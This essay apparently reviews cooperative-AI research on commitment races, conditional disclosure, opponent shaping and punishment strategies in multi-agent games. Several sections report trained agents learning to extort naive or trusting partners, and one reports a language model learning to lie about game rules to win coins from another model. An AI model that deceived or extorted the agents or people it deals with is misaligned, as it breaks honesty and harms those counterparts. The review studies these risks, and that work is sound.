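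The blog post *boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races*, written with Clifton as a mentor, proposes a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision depend on what the others decide. The author admits that the delay would start new races, which would need further rules. The proposal also depends on wide adoption, because an agent with another way to bind itself could ignore the protocol and commit at once.

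Clifton suggests that agents could add fallbacks to their commitments, agreeing in advance to try another bargaining process if their first demands clash, and another if that fails. Safe Pareto improvements are a special kind of fallback. He also proposes an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments the people who supervise AI systems should encourage or discourage. Such a manual could make agents slower to bind themselves without making their threats more believable. That would make it a safer intervention than a better commitment device, although a more cautious agent might also let a faster rival commit first.

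### Do contracts avoid these problems?

Dafoe and colleagues suggested that commitments requiring several parties' consent might favour cooperation, and Leskelä gives another reason to think so. Many ways of proving one's intentions need help from the other side. An AI that is too complicated for its rivals to understand might have to let a far more powerful arbitrator inspect it, or find an intermediary that both sides already trust. Two AIs that expect to gain from a deal have reason to share this burden, whereas the target of a threat does not want to help prove that the threat is real and may refuse to take part. Leskelä compares the would-be extortionist to a kidnapper, who cannot realistically ask a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

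Simple automatic devices are the exception, because outsiders can see how they work without help. Leskelä thinks they suit destructive threats well but may be too crude for complicated trade agreements. These devices therefore reverse the bias, since a controller that wrecks B's equipment may be easier to verify than a promise to divide the plant's output fairly under changing conditions. A threatener can also bind itself even if the target refuses to listen. Leskelä considers this unwise, but the target would still suffer if a threatener tried it.

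Contracts don't stop parties from committing to incompatible demands before they sign. No single contract can give each of two parties 60% of the electricity, but each can first commit to refusing any contract that gives it less than that. They then never sign a contract, and the dispute ends as it would have without one. Contracts help only if the parties are unable or unwilling to make such commitments beforehand.

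A contract also protects only those who sign it. Suppose A offers a third company, C, a large fee to wreck B's equipment if B refuses to hand over 15 units of electricity. If B believes C would do it for the money, B hands over the electricity and A never has to pay the fee. Because A and C both consent, this arrangement would satisfy a rule that allowed only multilateral commitments, but it would coerce B just as effectively as A's controller did.

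Unilateral and multilateral commitments are also hard to separate, because several unilateral commitments can add up to a multilateral one. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states separately pledge to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have done the same. An agent with a general ability to make such pledges could also use it to make threats. A developer who wanted the bias towards cooperation would have to offer agents a service that handled only contracts.

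Multilateral commitments therefore reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, and much depends on which commitments the enforcer will accept. Leskelä hopes that an arbitrator could prevent its own use for extortion by applying a basic rule against aggression, and argues that participants would on average benefit from such a rule. However, the arbitrator would need to consider more than whether the signatories consent, or it would approve the contract between A and C.

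### Revealing strength without revealing weakness

Private information causes conflict only if agents can't or won't reveal it. Economists have an argument, known as unraveling, that the ability to prove one's strength can be enough for everyone's strength to become known. Suppose B might be one of three types, which would settle for 30, 20 or 5 units of electricity, and that B can prove its type without spending any resources. The toughest type does so, because A would otherwise mistake it for a weaker type. A then knows that a silent B would settle for 20 or less, so the middle type has reason to prove its type too. Only the weakest type stays silent, so A can infer its type as well.

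Unraveling prevents fights, though it leaves the weak exposed. But Clifton warns that better disclosure can increase conflict if it is only partly reliable. In the earlier case, A faces either a tough B that needs at least 30 units or a soft B that would accept 5. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is soft. That chance is too low for A to risk demanding more than 70 units, so A demands 70 and either type of B accepts.

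Now suppose that AI systems become easier to inspect, and A obtains a test that identifies B's type correctly 80% of the time. When the test indicates that B is soft, the chance that B is soft rises to about 73%, and A demands 95. In 12% of all encounters, the test misclassifies a tough B as soft and B fights, whereas there were no fights before. A still benefits from using the test, because its average payoff rises from 70 units to 75.6. A perfect test would end the fights again, but every soft B would face the demand for 95.

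*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines another obstacle. Proof of strength may also expose a weakness. In the paper's example, one country offers another a division of some territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. The second country also has a vulnerable point in one of two places, and the first doesn't know which. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it won't attack on a guess. If the second country admits inspectors to prove that its army is strong, they will also discover the vulnerable point.

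A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, and unraveling fails. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer and the two go to war. In this example, both would have been better off if the second country could have shown only its strength, but the facts that matter in a negotiation are not always so easy to separate.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

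DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let agents attach conditions to what they reveal. The second country could agree to admit inspectors on the condition that the first has already bound itself to a fair division and to not attacking the vulnerable point. In their model, each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices and determines what the player discloses and how it acts. If every device is of the expected kind, the players reveal everything to one another and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others withhold their private information from that player and punish it as severely as they can.

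They proved that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player at least what it could expect under this punishment, given what it knows about itself. This includes every outcome meeting that condition that is also efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Earlier theorems about commitment under private information also required the plan to make lying unprofitable, because players could lie about themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton could drop this requirement because their devices reveal only true information. The requirement matters in practice because, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed, a buyer and a seller who each hide what an item is worth to them cannot always trade when both would gain.

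The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- Players can verify what others disclose, so nobody can fake a strength or hide a weakness while claiming to reveal everything.
- They can read one another's devices and trust that the devices really control what happens.
- They share accurate beliefs about how likely each type of player is, and have access to a random signal that nobody can manipulate.
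- They submit their devices at the same time and all expect the same plan.

The last assumption is that the players have already agreed on which of the many possible plans to follow. Two players that submitted devices built around different plans would end up punishing each other, much like the AIs that both lock in 60%. The theorem therefore guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will find it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents still need to coordinate on a plan or be flexible about which one they accept.

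The scheme also relies heavily on punishment, so it is less purely cooperative than it may appear. If a player chooses to keep its secrets, the other players' devices treat this as a deviation and punish it. Among equals, this sustains a mutually beneficial exchange. A much stronger player could use the same rule to force a weaker one to reveal everything and accept a poor deal, provided the deal was slightly better for the weaker player than the punishment. The conditions don't prevent this coercion, although they do protect agents from someone who would exploit their secrets after a deal.

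DiGiovanni and Clifton also showed how computer programs could serve as these devices. They start from a 2004 construction by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which a program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, but even a trivial difference in their code makes both defect. A more robust program would simulate its counterpart and respond to its behavior, but two programs that simulate each other would go on doing so forever.

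To stop the loop, their program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and programs use a shared random signal so that they all do this together. A cheat can occasionally exploit this. If *u* is the most that any player could get in the game, a cheat can expect to gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1). With ε at 1%, that is about 2% of *u*. The program will also sometimes punish a counterpart that would have cooperated.

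In practice, an agent also has to show that the code it hands over governs its behaviour, and that code may reveal secrets the agent meant to disclose only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they inspect each other and report only what the agents' devices permit. If a copy tries to send anything else out, the environment deletes its contents. Even so, AI systems that different companies train separately may be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless the companies plan for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

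DiGiovanni and Clifton first posted their paper in April 2022, the same year Clifton warned about partial improvements. The warning is compatible with their theorem, which concerns an ideal that, according to the paper, no current AI system or human institution meets. But developers need to know what happens when systems make only partial progress towards that ideal, and the theorem doesn't help with this. Conditional disclosure is still a better candidate than general transparency, because an agent that can choose its conditions for disclosure is harder to exploit than one that any rival can inspect.

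### Commitment research that went ahead

Research on commitment in general continued despite CLR's warning, and much of it had other origins. Dafoe and colleagues had called for some of it in 2020, asking AI researchers to develop algorithms that find the best course of action to commit to, predict how others will respond to a commitment, and express commitments in precise languages. They discussed threats most directly in a separate part of the paper, on the downsides of cooperative skills. In the part on commitment, they count the inability to make credible threats, as well as promises, among the causes of failed cooperation. This makes sense if the threat is to punish cheats, but it also means their call for better commitments didn't exclude threats.

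Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, studied almost exactly this task. They asked how hard it is to compute the best commitment for a leader who can commit both to a strategy and to paying others if particular outcomes occur. Such payments can support cooperation, as when one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma pays the other not to defect. The paper's opening example is the following game, with the leader's payoff first in each pair.

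| | Leader chooses Top | Leader chooses Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower chooses Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower chooses Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower chooses Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader chooses Bottom and the follower chooses Middle, so the leader gets 0 and the follower gets 2. The leader can do better by committing to choose Top a third of the time and to pay the follower 1 unit whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three of the follower's options are then worth 2/3 on average. The model assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the follower chooses Left and the leader averages 1/3.

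Sauerberg and Oesterheld correctly present this as a case where commitment benefits the leader, but it also lowers the follower's payoff from 2 to 2/3 and the total from 2 to 1. Playing Top always reduces the leader's payoff by 1, and the only reason to commit to it is that it makes Middle, the follower's favourite, much less attractive. The commitment works rather like a threat, even though it doesn't depend on what the follower does. A developer applying the welfare test would count it as harmful in this game.

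One of their theorems, about three players who commit in turn, shows the threat more plainly. To make the second player obey, the leader promises the third an enormous payment for doing whatever hurts the second most if the second disobeys. The second player obeys, so the leader never has to pay. This is the arrangement in which A hires C to wreck B's equipment. The theorem shows that a computer can find the leader's best commitment efficiently if the players commit to definite actions. If they can commit to random mixtures of actions, the problem is intractable in general.

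The paper's main text treats the payment as a step in a proof and doesn't discuss threats or coercion. Sauerberg acknowledges financial support from CLR, and Oesterheld acknowledges grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation. This shows that researchers close to the warning continued to work on general tools for commitment. It doesn't show that either organisation weighed the paper's coercive uses and accepted them, since funders often support a researcher's work as a whole. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest studying weaker forms of commitment, such as an agent's ability to rule out certain actions without binding itself to any other. That would cover disarmament, but also the driver who throws away the steering wheel.

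In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) called for more research on commitment devices that use cryptography and blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls. They point out that such devices already coordinate trading programs with millions to billions of dollars at stake. Their examples come largely from disputes over the profit that someone can make by choosing which transactions enter a blockchain and in what order. The abstract discusses attacks on the devices at length, such as breaches of privacy or manipulation by a mediator, but doesn't mention extortion by someone who uses a device as intended. A more secure device would protect the people making a contract, but it would also make an extortionist's commitment more reliable.

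More recent work has brought the idea of agents reading each other's code closer to practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The models wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton had described such abilities as out of reach for the systems of their time. However, the players reveal only the programs they submit, and the language models that wrote them remain as hard to read as before.

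Deception and collusion stand out as dangers in this newer work more than threats do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes a review of commitment by reading code. The review notes that language models have behaved both cooperatively and deceptively in these games, and that agents relying on inspection will need practical safeguards. It mentions safe Pareto improvements as a response to some of the risks.

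*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves what happens when any two programs from a library of eight play each other, with every proof checked by the proof software Lean. People wrote some of the proofs, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote others. The paper uses the outcomes to work out which programs players would choose in equilibrium, and it repeats the analysis with other libraries because the answer depends on which programs are available. The results of any study that used such games to learn whether readable code encourages threats would also depend on the library, since players can't choose to extort if it contains no extortionate program.

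## Training AIs to understand, persuade and shape other agents

Few agents will be able to read the code that controls their counterparts, so most will have to infer what another agent believes and wants from what it says and does. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. An agent that is good at this can also try to change the other agent, by persuading it or by rewarding only some of its behaviour. Machine-learning researchers use the term opponent shaping for choosing actions partly for their effect on another agent's future behaviour. Experiments on shaping are unusually useful for screening because researchers often record what both sides gained or lost.

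### How opponent shaping works

Suppose companies A and B share the plant every day, and each day both either keep to their shares or overdraw. In the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a company that keeps to its share gives up 0.5 and adds 1.5 to the other's payoff. Suppose A always overdraws the day after B does, and keeps to its share with probability *q* the day after B keeps to its own. If B keeps to its share on a fraction *f* of days, A does so on a fraction *qf*, and their average payoffs are

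A: 1.5*f* − 0.5*qf*

B: 1.5*qf* − 0.5*f*

B gains by raising *f* whenever *q* is above one third. Now suppose both are naive learners, meaning each keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own payoff and treats the other's as fixed. A can save a little by lowering *q*, so it keeps lowering it. Once *q* drops below one third, B does better by overdrawing, *f* falls to 0, and both companies end up with nothing. If A understood how B learns, it would see that lowering *q* teaches B to overdraw.

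Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this insight into a learning rule, known as LOLA. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take one naive learning step, and takes account of its own influence on that step:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine each agent's behaviour, V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs, and δ and η set the size of the learning steps. ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The term δ∇₁V₁ is the update a naive learner would make. The final term multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's behaviour by how far agent 1 can steer that change.

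Leaving out the common factor δ, A's naive term is −0.5*f*, which pushes *q* down. Its shaping term is η × (1.5 − 0.5*q*) × 1.5, which pushes *q* up. If *q* is 0.6 and both *f* and η are 0.5, the two terms are −0.25 and +0.9, so A becomes more willing to return B's cooperation, purely out of self-interest.

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player scored −1 in a round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 0 and the other player −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to constant defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and usually learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but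 the LOLA agent gained more, and Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as a way to exploit naive learners.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A can use the same understanding of B to decide how little it needs to give back. The table shows what happens if A fixes *q* and B learns its best response.

| A's probability of returning B's cooperation (*q*) | B's best response | A's payoff | B's payoff |
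|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | Always keep to its share | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | Always keep to its share | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | Always keep to its share | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Always overdraw | 0 | 0 |

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that strategies of this kind exist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. With *q* at 0.6, A's long-run payoff is always three times B's. If B cooperates half the time, for example, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.2. B can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, which raises A's payoff by three times as much.

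In both tit-for-tat and extortion, A threatens to overdraw if B overdraws first. The strategies differ only in how reliably A rewards B for giving in. Training A to make this threat and predict B's reaction would give it nearly everything it needs for either strategy.

B can fight back by refusing to cooperate until A offers better terms. With *q* at 0.6, B loses 0.4 a round by refusing and A loses 1.2, so if A is also learning, it has good reason to give way. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can encourage fairness and cooperation. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that extortioners don't last in an evolving population. But the first defence needs a target that can hold out, and the second needs a population that can adapt, so neither works against a fixed extortioner whose target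 only wants more points next round.

People can be such targets. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs that used extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long and the volunteers knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

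### Shaping over a longer horizon

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a method that plays a long series of games against a learning opponent and treats each game as a single move in a larger game. It learns by trial and error how to act now so that the opponent's later behaviour earns it more reward, and it doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule.

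With the same payoffs Foerster and colleagues used, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, slightly worse than if it had defected every time. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. The naive learner adjusted too slowly to escape. M-FOS also beat LOLA, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but two copies of M-FOS largely settled on tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01.

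M-FOS's victory over LOLA depended on the search method used to train it. Lu and colleagues tried two methods and reported the better result for each matchup. Against LOLA, one method produced the exploitative strategy, while the other settled near mutual cooperation, with scores of −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA. Both versions had the same goal and opponent, so a developer could not have predicted the outcome from the goal or the opponent.

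They also tested LOLA in the game of Chicken, where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100. LOLA agents drove straight ahead to pressure their opponents into swerving. This worked against naive learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other made incompatible demands and averaged −85.96 each, close to the worst possible result. The same method had produced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

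### How extortioners come to cooperate

Two agents that both know how to extort still often end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) first trained shaping agents against naive learners, which the agents learned to extort. They then paired the shaping agents with each other, leaving neither with a naive learner to exploit. Extortion rewards the opponent for cooperating more, so each agent pushed the other towards cooperation.

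The first stage was necessary. Groups of only shaping agents remained stuck in mutual defection, while groups that also contained naive learners reached cooperation. The shapers in the mixed groups learned to cooperate with each other through practice at exploiting the naive learners, whom they continued to extort.

This also explains LOLA's success. LOLA models its opponent as taking a few naive learning steps from its current strategy, so the modeled opponent stays close to the real one, which is also a shaper and hard to extort. When Meulemans and colleagues extended LOLA's lookahead to 20 steps, it greatly overestimated how pliable its opponent was. This made LOLA worse at cooperating and better at extortion. Pairs of these agents tried to extort each other and did badly, while a new naive learner facing one of them accepted unfair terms.

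*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can learn all this without a special shaping algorithm. The researchers trained small sequence models, the broad type of network behind language models, with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to repeat whatever earns it reward. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents learned to work out who they were facing and adapt within a single game, and pairs of learners ended up cooperating.

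Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to its partner and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. When the researchers trained two such extortioners against each other, both became cooperative. An agent's ability to adapt to its partner, which most users would want, therefore made it open to extortion.

### What better understanding adds

Dafoe and colleagues mention that Machiavelli and Sun Tzu both advised learning an adversary's capabilities and intentions. In the shaping experiments, researchers can control how much an agent knows about its opponent, which allows a narrow test of what the agent does with such knowledge.

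Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA agents in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player collect coins on a small grid. A player gains a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Agents that could see each other's exact parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the other's strategy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, so better understanding led to more cooperation in this game.

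In Matching Pennies, one player wins exactly what the other loses, so better understanding can only help one side at the other's expense. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) compared shaping agents with different kinds of memory in this game. An agent that remembered how its opponent had changed between episodes won an average of 0.9 per round from its opponent. An agent that remembered only the previous step did no better than chance, because it could not track how its opponent was learning.

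Knowing more about an opponent can even prevent cooperation. When Weis and colleagues told their agents at the start what kind of opponent they faced, the agents defected against each other. They no longer needed to learn to adapt, so the mutual pressure that otherwise produced cooperation never developed. An agent's knowledge of its opponent thus helped, harmed or did nothing for that opponent, depending on the game and on how the agents had learned, so it is hard to give theory of mind a single rating.

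### Shaping among language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi extended shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). They had two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, play each other by writing a single word or letter for each move. One copy updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour in one episode affected its opponent in the next.

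The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones. Payoffs are averages per round, and their scale differs between studies and games. The last column compares the pair's total payoff with that of two ordinary learners.

| Experiment | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues | −1.99 each | −1.28 | −1.54 | +1.16 |
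| Prisoner's Dilemma, Lu and colleagues | −1.98 each | −0.51 | −2.14 | +1.31 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | +2.06 |
| Chicken, Garcia Segura and colleagues | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| Matching Pennies, Garcia Segura and colleagues | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt, Garcia Segura and colleagues | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | +5.32 |

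In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled for hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper led its partner to the stag in every run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same algorithm left its opponent with a tenth of the payoff from mutual defection. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself.

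One small model choosing between two moves is a much simpler case than a commercial negotiation. The shaping also required the opponent to retrain on its own games, which many deployed models don't do. But Weis and colleagues' results suggest that an agent that only adapts during a conversation may be vulnerable too, and language models routinely do this.

### Honesty and deception in negotiation

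Agents that can talk can also influence each other through messages. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called Trust-and-Split to study this. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

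Honest players can let whoever values the coins more take all of them. Each player then averages 50 a round, because each gets the winning hand half the time. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5. Both hands become public afterward, so a player can catch a liar and respond in the next round.

Piche and colleagues first trained language models against copies of themselves with ordinary reinforcement learning. The models truthfully reported their hands to each other, then claimed all the coins. An evaluation of honesty alone would have scored them well, although they lost almost half of what they could have earned.

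The researchers then used the same method to train Qwen 2.5 7B against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to gain at the larger one's expense. It sometimes lied about the rules. When its opponent had rock, for example, the smaller model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, Qwen exploited its opponent in a similar way.

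Lying is the one-sided use of a negotiating skill that Dafoe and colleagues warned about, though it isn't coercion because it involves no threat. The experiment also shows how easily lying can arise when a model is rewarded for coins and its opponent is gullible, even if nobody rewards the lying itself. The result doesn't show how often a current model would be deceived this way, because GPT-OSS-120B was running with its reasoning effort set to low and developers have since released far more capable models, which may also lie more convincingly.

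### How these skills fare on the tests

On the cooperative-bias test, shaping does not clearly favour either agreement or coercion. It produced the best joint result in Stag Hunt but nearly total exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the results depended heavily on whether the opponent could also shape. Negotiation skill looks no better on this test. GPT-OSS-120B kept heeding a claim it could have refuted from the rules of rock-paper-scissors, which weakens Dafoe and colleagues' hope that cheap talk would favour cooperation because a listener can ignore it.

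The welfare test would also pass some of the exploitation if it simply summed the two agents' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even the extremely exploitative split of 3.96 to 0.10 gave the pair roughly double their total under mutual defection.

Shaping does poorly on CLR's checks for backfire, both for the agents that shape and for the agents they shape. Shapers learn to demand more, and two of them crashed in the game of Chicken. Agents that readily adapt to others become easier to exploit. These checks come closest to describing what went wrong in the experiments, and researchers could apply them to these games fairly easily, since the payoffs already show who gained at whose expense.

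On this evidence, general skill at modelling and influencing others deserves low priority as a way of reducing conflict, but not rejection. Despite their warnings, Dafoe and colleagues wanted the field to develop these skills.

### Would these skills arrive anyway?

Some people working on cooperative AI reply that companies will build these abilities regardless, so the useful work is to study them and steer them towards mutual benefit. The experiments support that prediction quite well. Foerster and colleagues published LOLA three years before cooperative AI had its own research agenda. Lu and colleagues suggested applying M-FOS to trading models and recommendation systems, which have obvious commercial appeal. Ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to produce both the extortion that Weis and colleagues observed and the lies told to GPT-OSS-120B.

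The reply is a good argument for measuring how easily current models can be misled and for training them to resist, but a weaker one for building stronger shapers. To shape its opponent, a model in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments needed the algorithm they had designed as well as a fuller record of past moves. They acknowledge that others could use the technique for exploitation, and hope their work will help people develop countermeasures.

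### Does rewarding mutual benefit remove the exploitation?

If agents will acquire these skills anyway, a developer can still try to change what they use them for. Garcia Segura and colleagues altered the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest reward, without changing its opponent's rewards. The shaper then brought about mutual cooperation in every run. The opponent's average reward was 2.86, compared with 1.00 without a shaper and 0.10 with a selfish one. This removed the motive for exploitation in that game, but the algorithm was the same, so anyone who restored the original rewards could produce the exploitative shaper again.

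Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs instead worked less well. It made the shaper cooperate while its opponent defected. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in Trust-and-Split. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them.

They therefore tried to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, using a method called Advantage Alignment. It adds a term to ordinary training that reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages those actions when it has done worse. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

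| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum-of-rewards agent and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and sum-of-rewards agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to beat one of them, it learned to cooperate because that was the most profitable response. This result is a substantial improvement on GPT-OSS-120B. But two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and an attempt to repeat the training on another family of models failed.

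The last row of the table is more worrying because an Advantage Alignment agent did better than its partner when that partner cooperated unconditionally. The difference is modest and the results varied a lot between runs, but the effect was clearer in a similar game without messages, where the Advantage Alignment agent averaged 134 and the unconditional cooperator averaged 103. Full cooperation would have given each about 128. The Prisoner's Dilemma was the only game in which these agents did not take advantage of unconditional cooperators.

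Rewarding mutual benefit can reduce exploitation, but some of what looks like a cooperative character is a response to opponents who can defend themselves. Meulemans and colleagues' agents showed this more clearly by cooperating with their equals and extorting naive learners, without being told which was which. A developer who tested such an agent only against copies of itself or other strong models would see almost nothing wrong. A more revealing test would pair it with partners that are trusting, slow to learn or unable to retaliate, and check whether those partners do as well as they would have done with each other.

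## Teaching AIs to punish defection

Partners that cannot retaliate are the easiest to exploit, so an obvious remedy is to teach cooperative agents to punish anyone who cheats them. This training is awkward to screen for coercion because punishment sustains cooperation by acting as a threat.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between companies A and B, A gains by overdrawing every day if B never retaliates. If B instead responds to any overdraft by overdrawing the next day, A gets 1.5 on the day it cheats and at most 0 on the next. That total is less than the 2 A would get over two days by keeping to its share, so A does better not to cheat, provided it cares enough about the second day.

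B's rule coerces A, but only into keeping a deal that benefits both. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that punishment is often critical for cooperation, and that coercive ability can do good in the right hands. Parents sometimes have to hold a child back from a busy road, for instance, and many people think a functioning state needs a monopoly on violence.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games that reward selfish play. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In one-off games, the models achieved only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved 59% when they played the same partner repeatedly and could retaliate, 70% with mediators, and 80% with contracts, but only 23–32% with records of how a new partner had treated others.

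Tewolde and colleagues also proved that repetition, mediation and contracts can each sustain full cooperation among rational players. All the proofs rely on a threat that if anyone stops cooperating, everyone will revert to a worse outcome, possibly forever.

### Learning tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is simple in the Prisoner's Dilemma because every move is plainly cooperative or not. In more realistic settings, an agent has to work out what cooperation would look like, and its partner may still be learning, so an odd move could be an innocent mistake. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, proposed a method called learning tit-for-tat for these conditions. It works as follows:

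1. The people deploying the agents choose a welfare function, which is a formula for scoring how good an outcome is for everyone together. Clifton and Riché used the sum of the two players' rewards.
2. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises this score. It separately learns a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward.
3. After each episode of 20 moves, the agent compares two explanations of the other player's behaviour. One is that the other player is also learning to maximise the welfare function, with some random exploration. The other is a flexible model that could fit almost any behaviour.
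4. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent concludes that the other player is defecting and punishes it for one episode.

An agent announces when it is punishing, and the punished agent doesn't retaliate. This prevents feuds but relies on honest announcements. An agent could defect and call it punishment, a tactic that no opponent in the experiments tried.

Clifton and Riché tested the method in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where each player can gain by taking coins of the other's colour. Two copies of the agent learned to cooperate in both games. The researchers also built an exploiter that simulated the agent's test and cheated whenever it expected to escape detection. The exploiter eventually cooperated too, apparently because it came to expect punishment. The agent did less well against an ordinary selfish learner, which it punished effectively while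 receiving low payoffs itself.

The designer also has to decide how much evidence the agent needs before it punishes. A cutoff of 0.55 requires only slight evidence, and 0.95 requires strong evidence. The table shows average payoffs per move over 4,000 moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the agent's payoff first. Full cooperation gives each player −1, and constant mutual defection gives each −2.

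| Agent's cutoff | Against a copy of itself | Against an exploiter designed to beat the 0.95 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The most easily provoked agents did somewhat worse with their own copies, probably because they made more false accusations, but they made cheating very unprofitable. The most patient agents did better with each other but lost more to the exploiter. Every pairing of these agents and exploiters eventually reached mutual cooperation, so the choice of cutoff mattered mainly in the short run.

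### When both sides think they are being fair

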